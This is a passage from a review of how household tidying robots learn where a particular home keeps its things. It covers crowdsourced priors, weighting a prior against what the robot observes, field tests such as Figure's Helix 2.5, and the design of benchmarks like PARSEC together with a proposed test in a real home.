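A robot has the most reason to be cautious about moving an object when someone seems to have chosen its place, and little reason when the object is a sock on the stairs or groceries still in their bag. It could therefore put away new shopping and pick things up off the floor on fairly modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence before moving something that has stood on a shelf for months.

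For objects in between, the robot can make its mistakes easy to fix. If it is unsure about the honey by the kettle and the worktop has to be clear, it can put the jar on a tray in plain view, where a wrong guess takes a few seconds to correct. Someone still has to empty the tray, so the robot should ask about everything on it at once.

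## Working in a home the robot has not seen before

On its first day in a home, a robot has no record of past arrangements there and nobody has corrected it yet, so it has to start from what it learned elsewhere. How much of that still applies depends on whether the object, the rooms or the people are new.

### New objects, new rooms and new people

Suppose the robot has worked for the tahini's owner for a year, and the owner buys a pasta machine. The kitchen and the owner's habits haven't changed, so the robot only has to work out what the machine resembles and then look at where the owner keeps similar things.

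An owner who moves to a flat with drawers instead of shelves probably still wants sandwich ingredients together and the everyday mug near the kettle. The robot should keep what it knows about the person and drop what it knows about particular surfaces. This is easiest when its knowledge doesn't refer to furniture, as with the four weights that Fashae and colleagues measured. The robot can also reuse a written rule if someone replaces the name of the shelf. PEM would need new observations, because much of what it learns is tied to the surfaces of a single room.

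If a tenant moves out and leaves the robot to the next tenant, the robot will recognise the kitchen and most of what is in it but still put things in the wrong places. A year of records about the previous tenant could make its predictions worse than having no records at all. The robot should keep its map of the cupboards but stop using those records to predict where the new tenant wants things.

A newly bought robot faces unfamiliar objects, rooms and people all at once. Researchers have mostly tested it on the objects and the rooms.

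### Asking many people where things go

A robot with no history of a home can fall back on a commonsense prior about where things belong. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) collected judgements for such a prior from 372 people online. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's surfaces into three groups: where the object would be after tidying, where it would be before tidying, and where it was unlikely to be at all. Participants also ranked the surfaces in the first two groups, since one person may prefer the pantry for a can of food and another the cabinet. The researchers combined 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room and collected ten judgements for each combination, which took participants 1,633 hours.

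The "before tidying" answers are useful because they describe the mess people expect to find, whereas TIDEE learned from objects that researchers had scattered at random.

Kant and colleagues measured how much people agreed on where objects belong using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For about 90 per cent of the data, agreement was "fair to moderate", which usually means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, which tend to have specific places, and less about fruit, packaged food and medicines. The low agreement on medicines is a problem for a robot because common sense is a weak guide to where they belong, and a mistake could be dangerous.

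Even these figures overstate how much people agree, because the researchers kept only the eight most similar judgements out of every ten before calculating agreement. For example, if three people in ten would put bread in the fridge, dropping two of them leaves one in eight.

Kant and colleagues gave a simulated robot perfect knowledge of the collected judgements, so it always chose a place that more than half of the participants considered correct. On average, only about 65 per cent of them agreed with each placement. A robot that relies on a prior and treats every home alike probably can't do much better, however good its model of common sense.

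### How well language models ranked the places

Kant and colleagues then tested whether a language model could predict the judgements for new kinds of object. Their method splits the question in two:

$$P(\text{surface},\text{room}\mid\text{object})=P(\text{room}\mid\text{object})\times P(\text{surface}\mid\text{object},\text{room})$$

The split matters because whether a type of surface suits an object can depend on the room. A fruit basket may belong on a kitchen counter but not on a bathroom counter.

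They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn the names of objects, rooms and surfaces into embeddings. They then trained a small network to bring the embedding of an object in a room close to the embedding of the surface people ranked highest for that object in that room. The scores below are for kinds of object that were not in the training data. A score of 1 means every correct place ranked above every incorrect one.

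| Method | Ranking surfaces within a room | Ranking rooms |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the judgements | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GloVe (older word embeddings), trained on the judgements | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa without this training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Random order | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Without training, RoBERTa did slightly worse than a random order. The trained model's knowledge of where things go therefore came largely from the participants, and the embeddings helped extend it to new objects. The room scores are less informative, because most objects have several acceptable rooms and a random order already does fairly well.

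The trained ranking worked much less well when a simulated robot had to use it to tidy a house. Picking things up and putting them down always worked in the simulation, so the robot could fail only by not finding objects or by misjudging where they belonged. Even when the researchers told it where everything was, it put only 44 per cent of objects of familiar kinds in a correct place, and 32 per cent of objects of new kinds. This was partly because the robot used the same ranking to decide what was out of place. It sometimes moved none of the misplaced objects even though it had found them all, and it sometimes moved objects that were already in the right place.

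These errors add up over a whole house. The robot had about four objects to put right and a 44 per cent chance of succeeding with each, so it should succeed with all of them about 4 per cent of the time, which matches the measured rate. When it also had to explore the house by itself, it tidied 1 per cent of houses completely.

### When any sensible place counts as correct

Newer models can choose sensible places without special training. In *RoboTidy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 500 simulated household scenes with two to five containers each and tested Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. It chose an acceptable container for 92.7 per cent of objects when given no examples of how anything in the scene was sorted, and for 94.6 per cent when given two examples per container. Another comparison in the paper gives 94.0 and 95.6 per cent for the same model.

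These scores are far higher than Housekeep's, but the robot had at most five containers to choose from, and the researchers decided which ones were acceptable. They sorted objects by material or size, use, safety and hygiene. If these criteria led to different containers, they put one first and counted the others as correct too. A model can therefore score well by using common sense, without learning anything about a particular person, so it is unsurprising that the examples helped only a little. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model did almost as well as the 72-billion-parameter one, which also suggests that the test was easy.

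TidyBot's benchmark accepted only the container that followed the user's own scheme, and the examples doubled the accuracy achieved with common sense alone. Part of the difference may come from the models, since TidyBot's was older, but most of it probably comes from how a correct answer was defined. On its first day in a home, a robot with a good language model will rarely do anything absurd, but it will often do something the owner doesn't want.

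### Weighing the prior against the home

The robot's first observations of the home should start to replace the prior. Suppose 30 per cent of homes keep bread in the fridge, and this home has put it there on all five occasions the robot knows about. A simple way to combine the two is to treat the prior as if it were a number of earlier observations:

$$P(\text{fridge})=\frac{k\,m+n_{\text{fridge}}}{k+n}$$

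Here $m$ is the share of placements expected to be in the fridge, based on other homes, which is 0.3, and $k$ is the number of observations the prior counts as. The robot has seen $n$ placements in this home, $n_{\text{fridge}}$ of them in the fridge. If it has seen five, all in the fridge, the estimated share for this home is (3 + 5)/15, or 53 per cent, when the prior counts as ten observations, and (0.6 + 5)/7, or 80 per cent, when it counts as two.

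| Placements seen, all in the fridge | Prior worth 2 observations | Prior worth 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 53% | 36% |
| 5 | 80% | 53% |
| 20 | 94% | 77% |

The choice of $k$ can change what the robot does. If the robot acts only when it has at least a two-in-three chance of being right, then after five placements it should put a new loaf in the fridge if the prior counts as two observations ($k = 2$), but not if it counts as ten ($k = 10$). Only separate placements by household members count.

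The right value of $k$ depends on how much homes differ, which the figure of 30 per cent doesn't show. It could mean that three homes in ten always keep bread in the fridge and the other seven never do. One deliberate placement would then be nearly enough to tell which kind of home the robot is in. Even if people put bread in the wrong place 5 per cent of the time, seeing it in the fridge once raises the chance that this home keeps it there from 30 to 89 per cent, and seeing it there twice raises the chance to 99 per cent.

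But the same 30 per cent could come from homes that are all alike. Perhaps every household puts bread in the fridge when the weather is hot, which is three days in ten. If the robot found bread there five days in a row, that would mostly mean the week was hot, and the robot should still expect to find it there on about 30 per cent of days over the year.

Most objects are somewhere in between. Let $v$ be the variance between homes in how often bread goes in the fridge. If these rates follow a beta distribution, the standard curve for a share between 0 and 1, then

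$$k=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1$$

When $m$ is 0.3, the prior carries as much weight as about ten observations if the standard deviation between homes is 0.14, and about two if it is 0.26. The robot should therefore trust what it sees in the new home sooner when homes differ more.

Estimating $v$ requires observing the same object several times in each of many homes. Housekeep's judgements can't provide this, because a single answer from each person doesn't show whether people have different fixed habits or whether each person's choices vary from day to day. A company with robots in thousands of homes could collect suitable data if its customers agreed to share it. Until then, the robot could use disagreement between people's answers as a rough guide. It should adapt quickly for packaged food and fruit, where answers differ a lot. A hammer in a kitchen drawer is more likely to be misplaced, so the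 robot should see it return there a few times before deciding that it belongs there.

Where a household keeps other items can also improve the robot's initial estimate. Suppose this household keeps its flour in the fridge, and 70 per cent of households that do so also keep their bread there. The robot should then start with a 70 per cent estimate that the bread belongs in the fridge, instead of 30 per cent. If the initial estimate carries the weight of ten observations, seeing bread put in the fridge five times would raise it to 80 per cent instead of 53. Collaborative filtering makes this kind of adjustment automatically.

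### Differences between households and countries

A prior also depends on which homes it was drawn from. American shops sell eggs chilled and most people there keep them in the fridge, while British shops sell them from ordinary shelves and many people leave them on the worktop. If 90 per cent of homes in one country and 30 per cent in another refrigerated their eggs, a prior that pooled equal numbers of both would start at 60 per cent, which is wrong for both countries. A robot that knows which country it is in could start with that country's figure. If it doesn't know, it should give the pooled prior little weight, because the pooled homes differ so much.

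A language model's common sense has the same weakness, since some countries and languages contribute far more of its training text than others. Its output may also reflect the majority's habit without showing how large the majority is. A robot that learns only that "bread goes in the bread bin" can't tell whether one home in three or one in a hundred keeps it elsewhere.

Scoring by majority hides minority habits. Housekeep counts a place as correct only if more than half of the participants chose it, so a robot that put bread in the fridge for the 30 per cent of households that want it there would get no credit. Majority scoring is a reasonable way to test common sense, but a company that trained robots to maximise such a score would be teaching them to go against those households' preferences.

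Households also differ widely for reasons unrelated to country. Fashae and colleagues' participants arranged even the same room very differently. Knowing the country may therefore help the robot place eggs, but the robot will learn more about where most objects belong by looking in the cupboards.

### Physical skill in unfamiliar homes

Companies that make household robots have mainly worked on getting them to move and handle things in homes they have never entered. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announces a model for controlling robots, calls this kind of generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* says tidying is difficult because of narrow paths between furniture, soft objects that change shape and actions that need both hands.

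Figure published detailed counts from its September 2026 test in 30 homes. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented the homes and that its robots worked there without any new training. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's write-up, explains that Figure first trained Helix 2.5, the model that controls the robot, on recordings of human behaviour. Figure then trained separate versions to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, using data from other places. It collected no data in the 30 homes, and the toys, towels and bedding used in the test were not in the training data for the three chores.

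To measure the effect of the human recordings, Figure also tested versions without that first stage of training. Each version made 140 attempts at its chore.

| Chore | With the human recordings | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Putting toys in a basket | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

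Figure's text gives the last figure as 9 per cent, though its counts work out at 8.3.

The 40 per cent success rate for toys understates how well the robot handled individual toys. People scattered 13 to 15 toys over the floor, sofa and tables, and the robot succeeded only if it put them all in the basket. It had a minute per toy, and the attempt failed if someone had to step in for safety. If the robot was equally likely to fail on each of 14 toys, independently of the others, a 40 per cent chance of finishing would mean that it handled about 94 per cent of individual toys correctly.

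Others in the industry disagreed about what the result means. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese press report, quotes Tony Zhao, head of the rival company Sunday Robotics, as defining useful work as generalisation plus reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that a 44 per cent failure rate shows such systems don't generalise at all. That seems too harsh, since the robots succeeded more than six times as often with the human recordings as without them, in homes where Figure had collected no data. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that Figure's previous model needed data from the place it would work, and that the new one matched its success rate with half as much data for the chores. But Zhao has a point about reliability, because few people would keep a robot that failed to finish tidying the toys most evenings.

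The basket was chosen in advance as the place for the toys, so the test did not measure whether the robot can learn where a household keeps its things. The robot had to handle new objects and rooms, but the toys were Figure's and the homes were rentals, so there was no family whose preferences it had to follow.

### Combining skill with knowledge

Housekeep tested only whether a robot could work out where things belonged, and assumed it could always pick them up. The Helix 2.5 test covered only the physical task, in which Figure's robots had to move things to places that were already known.

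A robot in a real home has to choose the right place for each object and then put it there, and at present it seems more likely to fail at the choice. Suppose it handles 94 per cent of objects successfully, as the toy result suggests, and chooses the owner's preferred surface 61 per cent of the time, as APOLLO did on PARSEC. It would then put about 57 per cent of objects where the owner wanted them. Flawless handling would raise this only to 61 per cent, whereas always choosing the right surface would raise it to 94 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from very different tests. It may also be too high for a robot's first day in a home, because APOLLO had several past arrangements to learn from.

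Sun and colleagues measured both the choice of container and the physical action in the same simulation. With examples and an explicit list of what went where, their robot completed the physical action for 81.3 per cent of objects, and did so with an acceptable container for 74.5 per cent. Physical failures were more common than wrong choices, but the researchers defined "acceptable" generously, which made the choice easy. In a separate test of physical skill, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model picked up and placed an object in 98 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar simulated scenes. The researchers did not check in that test whether the container was the right one.

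Robot makers may use general-purpose models to supply the missing knowledge. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, rate tidying and folding laundry as the household tasks closest to deployment. They expect robots to rely increasingly on existing language and vision models to work out where objects belong, and report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of reasoning. They also argue that nobody will want to retrain a robot each time they buy new pans or rearrange the furniture.

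A general-purpose model can handle new objects and new rooms without the owner having to retrain it. For new people, it can only supply a prior, which would be the same for two neighbours with opposite habits, so the robot still has to look at what each of them keeps in the fridge. Sun and colleagues' system does roughly this first, scanning the containers in a room and listing their contents before it sorts anything. In a home, the robot would need permission before opening the cupboards.

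Companies may also be unintentionally gathering data for better priors. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes the collection of human recordings behind Helix 2.5, which had grown to more than 16 million videos from an app with users in over 100 countries. Figure collects the videos to teach robots how to handle objects, but if enough of them show people putting their own belongings away, they would also show where people in different countries keep their bread. Repeated videos from the same home would help to show how much a robot should rely on a prior about bread.

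## Testing whether a robot has learned a household's order

A test that counts how many objects are in the right place after a robot has tidied can give a high score to a robot that does nothing. In a home with 100 objects, ten of them out of place, that robot would score 90 out of 100.

| Robot | Objects in the right place afterwards | Net share of misplaced objects put right |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 90% | 0% |
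| Puts eight back and disturbs nothing | 98% | 80% |
| Puts eight back and misplaces twelve others | 86% | −40% |

In the first column, only eight points separate the idle robot from a very good one. The second column, which uses the same measure as the LLM-Personalize tests, shows the difference much more clearly.

The idle robot does even better if a researcher scores the room with the reward that the robot has inferred. Shah and colleagues point out that this reward is biased towards the status quo and will very likely rate the observed state highest. A robot that does nothing then gets the top score, whether or not it has learned anything useful about Alice. In their gridworlds, the researchers wrote Alice's true reward themselves, so they could measure what fraction of the maximum possible true reward the robot obtained. Nobody can write down a real household's true reward, so a test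 in a home needs another source of correct answers.

An object often has more than one right place, too. Suppose that for three objects in ten, a user is equally happy with either of two shelves and picks one at random. Even a perfect model of this user would match only half of those placements, so it would score 85 per cent overall. A model that scored 80 per cent would be close to that limit, but a researcher who did not know about the flexible preferences would think it was wrong about a fifth of the objects.

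### Hiding objects and asking for them back

The standard remedy is to take an arrangement that a real person made, remove some of the objects, ask the model to put them back, and compare the result with the original. Doing nothing no longer works, because the model has to place every removed object and the original shows where the person put each one. If the model may leave objects unplaced, however, it can still score by doing nothing. On APOR, leaving everything unplaced scores about 0.30.

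Ramachandruni and Chernova use three measures to compare the model's arrangement $A_G$ with the user's own, $A_G^*$. Placement accuracy is the share of the hidden objects $X_U$ that the model puts on the same surface as the user did:

$$\text{PA}=\frac{\#\{x\in X_U:\ s_G(x)=s^*(x)\}}{\#X_U}$$

Here $s_G(x)$ is the surface the model chose for object $x$, and $s^*(x)$ is the surface the user chose. The other two measures are scene edit distance, which is the fewest moves needed to make the model's arrangement match the user's, and the number of incorrectly grouped objects, which is the fewest moves needed to restore the user's groups, regardless of which surface each group is on.

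Suppose the user keeps a mug and a cup on shelf 1, and rice and pasta on shelf 2. The researcher hides all four, and two models put them back differently.

| Model's arrangement | Placement accuracy | Scene edit distance | Incorrectly grouped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and pasta on shelf 1, mug and cup on shelf 2 | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| Cup on shelf 1, mug, rice and pasta on shelf 2 | 75% | 1 | 1 |

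The grouping count is the smallest edit distance that any renaming of the shelves can give, so it is never larger than the edit distance under the original names. In the first arrangement, swapping the names of the two shelves would put everything in place. In the second, the mug would still have to be moved back to the cup's shelf, whatever the shelves were called.

None of these numbers measures how much a mistake matters. The first arrangement, with perfect grouping and an accuracy of zero, is fine if the resident doesn't mind which shelf is which, but it is a serious failure if shelf 1 is the only one that a resident in a wheelchair can reach. The scores also depend on which items the researcher hid. If only the mug had been missing, the second arrangement would have an accuracy of 0 per cent instead of 75, although the finished shelves would look the same.

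Hiding objects also leaves part of tidying untested, because the model never has to notice that something already on a shelf is wrong.

### PARSEC

The main benchmark of this kind is PARSEC. To build it, Ramachandruni and Chernova hired 75 online workers and kept the data of the 72 who passed attention checks. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one environment. There were 15 environments, three for each of five tasks: stocking a pantry, stocking a fridge, arranging a bathroom cabinet, arranging a bedroom dresser and decorating a display shelf. The sets mixed relevant objects with random ones, and workers arranged only those they thought belonged. This produced 432 arrangements with 93 kinds of object.

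The researchers then used each arrangement as a target and the same person's other five as past arrangements. They removed different objects from the targets and varied which past arrangements the model was given, producing about 110,000 examples. That is around 255 per arrangement, so the examples overlap heavily. The evidence about how people differ still comes from 72 people, or about five for each environment.

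The environments are of three types: identical surfaces stacked vertically, identical surfaces in a grid, and mixes of different surfaces, such as a fridge with shelves and drawers. In the harder of two experiments, the researchers left one type out of training and tested the models on it. The table shows placement accuracy in that experiment and the later results that Collin and Ayub reported for PEM and APOLLO.

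| Model | Average | Stacked | Grid | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| PEM | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| APRICOT without questions | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| TidyBot with one random past arrangement | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| ConSOR | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

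The averages are the published ones and differ slightly from the means of the other three columns.

The easier experiment tested the models on new users in environments that the models had trained on. ConSOR rose to 0.37, with most of the gain in mixed environments, while collaborative filtering stayed at 0.28, the same score as NeatNet. A second version of collaborative filtering, which uses both past arrangements and the current one, scored 0.23. Neither NeatNet nor this second version can handle an environment that was missing from its training data, so the table has no scores for them in such environments.

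Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that a model should combine past arrangements with the current one. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because their two best models also used GPT-4, which has far more commonsense knowledge than ConSOR or collaborative filtering. PEM's result strengthens the case, because it matches ContextSortLM without a language model or data from other people, by learning from the same user's past arrangements and using the current one. TidyBot used GPT-4 but had only one past arrangement, and it scored 15 points lower.

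APOLLO's lead of two points is harder to interpret. On PARSEC, it passed an object to the language model when PEM's top two probabilities were less than 0.15 apart. Collin and Ayub chose that threshold by trying several on saved predictions from the two models. If those predictions covered the same cases used to score APOLLO, the choice of threshold could account for part of the lead.

The language models in these tests are also old. ContextSortLM, APRICOT and TidyBot used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and APOLLO reused ContextSortLM's original predictions. The PARSEC scores are therefore a fair comparison of methods, but they are poor evidence of what a robot with a current language model could do.

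### How well a person would do

An accuracy of 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do on the same task. PARSEC has no such human score, but a related study, *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025), does. Its 74 participants photographed their kitchens and marked where they kept things such as bottle openers, painkillers and screwdrivers, producing 100 examples. Three other people then looked at the pictures, which showed every door closed, and guessed where each item was kept.

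They chose the right drawer or cupboard 38, 36 and 27 per cent of the time. A random choice was right 6 per cent of the time, because a picture showed about 19 possible places. The researchers' own system, which describes each cupboard in words and has a language model choose one, scored 23 per cent. Several models that worked directly from the picture scored between 1 and 8 per cent, but they had to draw a box around the right door, so some of them may have scored low because they drew the box badly, not because they chose the wrong place.

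In an unfamiliar kitchen with the doors closed, then, a person with ordinary common sense is right only about a third of the time, so a robot that scored 35 per cent there would do as well as a human guest. PARSEC should be easier, because its models are given what is on the shelves and how the same user arranged other sets of objects. Testing people on PARSEC would show how much room there is for improvement above 0.61. Asking some users to arrange the same set again a month later would also show this, since no model can be expected to match a user's arrangement much more closely than the user's own second attempt does.

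### When raters and accuracy disagree

Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 online raters to judge four of the models. Three raters judged each of 36 examples, chosen because all four models had produced different arrangements. Each rater first studied the user's past arrangements and wrote a summary of them, which let the researchers exclude people who weren't paying attention. The rater then marked any arrangement that perfectly matched the user's preferences and ranked all four. The table gives the percentage of raters who called each model's arrangement a perfect match.

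| Model | Stacked | Grid | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5 | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| APRICOT without questions | 45.2 | 43.2 | 7.1 |
| TidyBot with one random past arrangement | 21.4 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| ConSOR | 26.2 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| No model matched | 16.7 | 27.0 | 3.6 |

In two of the three types of environment, more raters approved of APRICOT's arrangements than of ContextSortLM's, although APRICOT was four points less accurate in one and seven in the other. The approval percentages fit groups of about 42, 37 and 28 raters, which would put APRICOT ahead by only two people in each of those two types. The rankings showed no significant difference between the models in either type. In mixed environments, about 17 raters approved of ContextSortLM's arrangements and two approved of APRICOT's, and ContextSortLM ranked significantly higher.

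The study therefore does not establish that people prefer APRICOT in simple environments. It does suggest that a difference of several points in accuracy can have no visible effect on human judgments in one setting, while a similar difference can decide them in another. In mixed environments, the gap was nine points in accuracy but much larger in approval. This is partly because approval required a perfect match, which one bad placement can spoil. But that requirement doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If each arrangement had five hidden objects and the models placed each one correctly 65 and 56 per cent of the time, they would get all five right about 12 and 6 per cent of the time. Those rates differ by a factor of two, whereas the approval rates differ by a factor of more than eight.

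The raters tolerated most variations but objected when a model put something irrelevant in a place with an obvious purpose, such as the vegetable drawer, or on a shelf that people want within easy reach. Their reactions suggest that placement accuracy misses how much an error matters to people, since it counts a jar in the vegetable drawer the same as a jar on the second shelf instead of the third.

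The raters are also an imperfect standard, because they were strangers judging what somebody else wanted. Some of those who rejected all four arrangements wrote that the user's preferences were unclear. A useful control would be to include the user's own arrangement among the models'. If raters called it a perfect match only 60 per cent of the time, then ContextSortLM's 60.7 per cent in mixed environments would be as high as any model could be expected to score.

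Placement accuracy is easy to measure and repeatable, which makes it suitable for comparing versions of one model. To find out whether a robot is good enough for a home, researchers would have to ask the user whether each difference from the original arrangement is just as good, slightly worse, or bad enough that they would move the object. The answers would distinguish flexible preferences from mistakes and show how serious each mistake is.

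### Results with newer models

Two recent benchmarks use much newer language models than PARSEC's, and both show how much a score depends on the test. *Inferring the Unspoken* measured how often a model could name a simulated person's preference after three demonstrations. The table covers preferences about where things go and how to handle them. Gemini was given video, while the other two models were given a perfect written record of every object and action.

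| Model | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | 63.3% | 31.9% |

GPT-5.5 named 92.5 per cent of the preferences after watching the person, but it named 82 per cent without seeing the person do anything. Most of its score therefore reflects common sense and the clues in the instruction, and watching added about ten points. Gemini gained far more from the demonstrations but still named fewer than two-thirds of the preferences. Its position is closer to that of a robot that has to rely on its cameras.

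The scores are much lower in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, which adapts Housekeep so that the user wants only one of several sensible places. Models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 chose that place 28.0 per cent of the time with no information about the user. TidyBot-style rules, written from ten labelled examples, raised this to 35.5 per cent. The paper's own method, CLIPR, asks the user questions before writing its rules, and reached 47.8 per cent. CLIPR's three-point lead over the next-best method is uncertain because the results varied widely between language models.

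TidyBot's rules scored 91.2 per cent on its own benchmark with a much older language model. A new model evidently doesn't guarantee a high score when the test offers several sensible places and the examples cover only a few of the objects. The paper also states that the preferences in its test belong to one invented profile, so the result shows whether a method can recover a known profile, but not whether real people resemble it.

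CLIPR's study with 30 participants comes closer to real preferences, though it concerned choices in a kitchen, such as which snack to serve, and not where to put things. Its rules led to the right choice 84 per cent of the time in situations like those CLIPR had asked about and 87 per cent in less familiar ones. All but one participant agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

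### Real, rule-based and simulated users

These scores differ partly because of who the users are. A researcher can invent users who follow fixed rules, have a language model play the users, or recruit real people.

| Users | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Personas that follow written rules | Whether a method can recover a rule with a known answer | How it copes with inconsistent or flexible people |
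| Users played by a language model | Where a design might fail for unusual habits or priorities | Whether real people have those habits, or would like the result |
| Real people arranging objects online | How closely a method can reproduce their choices | Whether they would live with the result |
| Residents in their own homes | Whether they keep what the robot does | Which of many simultaneous changes caused an effect |

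Rule-based personas are too regular to stand in for real people. When Ramachandruni and Chernova compared two of them with five people arranging the same fridge, the people's arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next, and some pairs of people differed much more than others. This is probably a large part of why ConSOR completed nearly every rule-based scene but did poorly on PARSEC.

A language model can play many more kinds of user. Recruiting enough real people with habits as unusual as those in APOR would take a long time. Collin and Ayub warn that the benchmark does not contain validated human preferences and cannot replace tests with real users or working robots.

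Simulation also lets researchers change one trait of a resident while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with real residents. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) tested an assistant that controls thermostats, fans and blinds. It used four versions of each of 50 personas, which differed only in whether the user cared more about comfort or about running the air conditioning less, and in whether the user volunteered details or waited to be asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each played all 200 users on two tasks. The assistant served the two priorities unequally, and satisfying a user's wish for comfort did not mean it could also keep the running time down. The paper treats this result as a design hypothesis that still needs testing with real users. A researcher could test a tidying robot the same way, by giving a simulated resident one new habit,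 such as keeping flour in the fridge, and changing nothing else.

A robot that does well with simulated residents may not do as well with real people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 people about their personalities and where they keep 15 everyday objects. They trained a language model on the answers, used it to simulate residents, and trained a predictor on the simulated data. For objects whose places vary most, such as phones and water bottles, the predictor chose the right room for the simulated residents 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a baseline that always chose the most common room.

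The 200 people compared the two sets of predictions without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the personalised one 36 per cent of the time for those objects, and 28 per cent for objects with a fixed place, such as toothbrushes. Li and colleagues emphasise the rise from 28 to 36, which supports their proposal to personalise only where people differ. But real people preferred the baseline for both kinds of object, although it had clearly lost in the tests with simulated people.

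Results also depend on which language model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of assistants that handle retail requests, changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate differed by nearly nine points between two versions of the same company's model, which is more than the gap between ContextSortLM and APRICOT on PARSEC. Using related models for both the user and the robot adds another risk, because both may favor the same place for flour.

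Language models are not dependable judges of a robot's tidying, either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users said which parts of a personalised research assistant's output they liked. Four language models predicted these answers no better than a rule that always gave the more common one. Judging a tidied shelf is a different task, but researchers who want to use a language model to grade a robot's tidying should first check its grades against the residents' own.

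### A test for a real home

A test in a home can combine the strengths of these methods, because the residents' own things serve as the hidden objects and the residents can judge the result. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

For the first two weeks, the robot only watches. The researchers record where things are, and each resident privately lists the objects that the robot must not move. The researchers use the record to identify unusual but consistent habits, such as returning flour to the fridge after every use. They also hold back some objects for testing that the residents have already put away at least once, so that the correct locations are established before the robot moves anything.

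| Part of the test | A good robot | A robot that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out objects | Puts them where the resident did | 0 of 40 right |
| 10 planted misplacements | Notices them and puts them back | 0 of 10 right |
| 10 objects in unusual but settled places | Leaves them there | 10 of 10 right |
| 10 objects that it must not move | Leaves them there | 10 of 10 right |

A robot that stands still does perfectly on two of the four parts and fails the other two. Researchers should report the four results separately, because an average would give this robot 20 out of 70.

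A resident should put the misplaced objects where they might end up on a busy evening, since randomly scattered ones would be too easy to spot. If the household has an unusual habit, such as keeping flour in the fridge, the researchers should also hand the robot a new bag of flour, because it could leave the old one in place without having learned anything. The robot will put the new bag in the fridge if it has learned the habit, or in the cupboard if it is relying on common sense.

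The test of forbidden objects needs stand-ins, such as an empty inhaler and copies of letters, so that a failure harms nobody. A robot that has 60 independent chances to move a forbidden object and never does could still have a true failure rate as high as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Repeating the test with the same inhaler on 60 successive nights does not provide 60 independent chances.

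The test needs other baselines besides a robot that does nothing. A robot that declines every object it receives shows how much credit a model gets just for abstaining. Another baseline puts each object where most households keep it, as in Li and colleagues' study, and another uses a current language model that knows nothing about this home. A robot that can't beat these last two may be tidying well, but it has not shown that it learned this household's order. For objects with a history, researchers should also include a simple rule that returns each one to where a resident last put it away.

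A test with forty objects can reveal a large difference between methods but not a small one. If a robot's true accuracy is 60 per cent, its score in one home could easily fall between 45 and 75 per cent. Testing in twelve such homes would narrow the range to about four points either side of 60, or somewhat more because objects in the same home are not independent. Researchers would need around 9,400 placements by each method to confirm a two-point lead, like APOLLO's over PARSEC, if the two methods handled different objects.

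After these tests, the robot works normally for at least six weeks while the researchers count corrections. A correction is counted when a resident takes something the robot put away and stores it somewhere else. Taking a mug to drink from doesn't count. Residents don't fix everything they dislike, so each week the researchers should also show each resident 20 of the robot's recent placements and ask which ones they would change.

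Suppose residents correct 5 of every 100 placements but say they would change 20. They are fixing about a quarter of the placements that bother them. If corrections later fall to 2 in 100 while residents would still change 20, the residents are putting up with more placements they dislike, and the robot has not improved. Asking each resident separately also shows whether one person's complaints are falling while another's rise.

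Throughout those weeks, the robot should leave a random selection of objects for the residents to put away, so that researchers keep getting new examples of correct placements. Researchers should also measure the residents' effort, for example with Hu and colleagues' questions about interruptions and keeping track of what the robot has learned.

### Studies that have done part of this

Li and colleagues say they simulate residents because long observation in homes is invasive and hard to scale. Levi Richter and colleagues told participants to keep sensitive things out of their photographs, then checked every picture by hand, which would be impractical with weeks of video.

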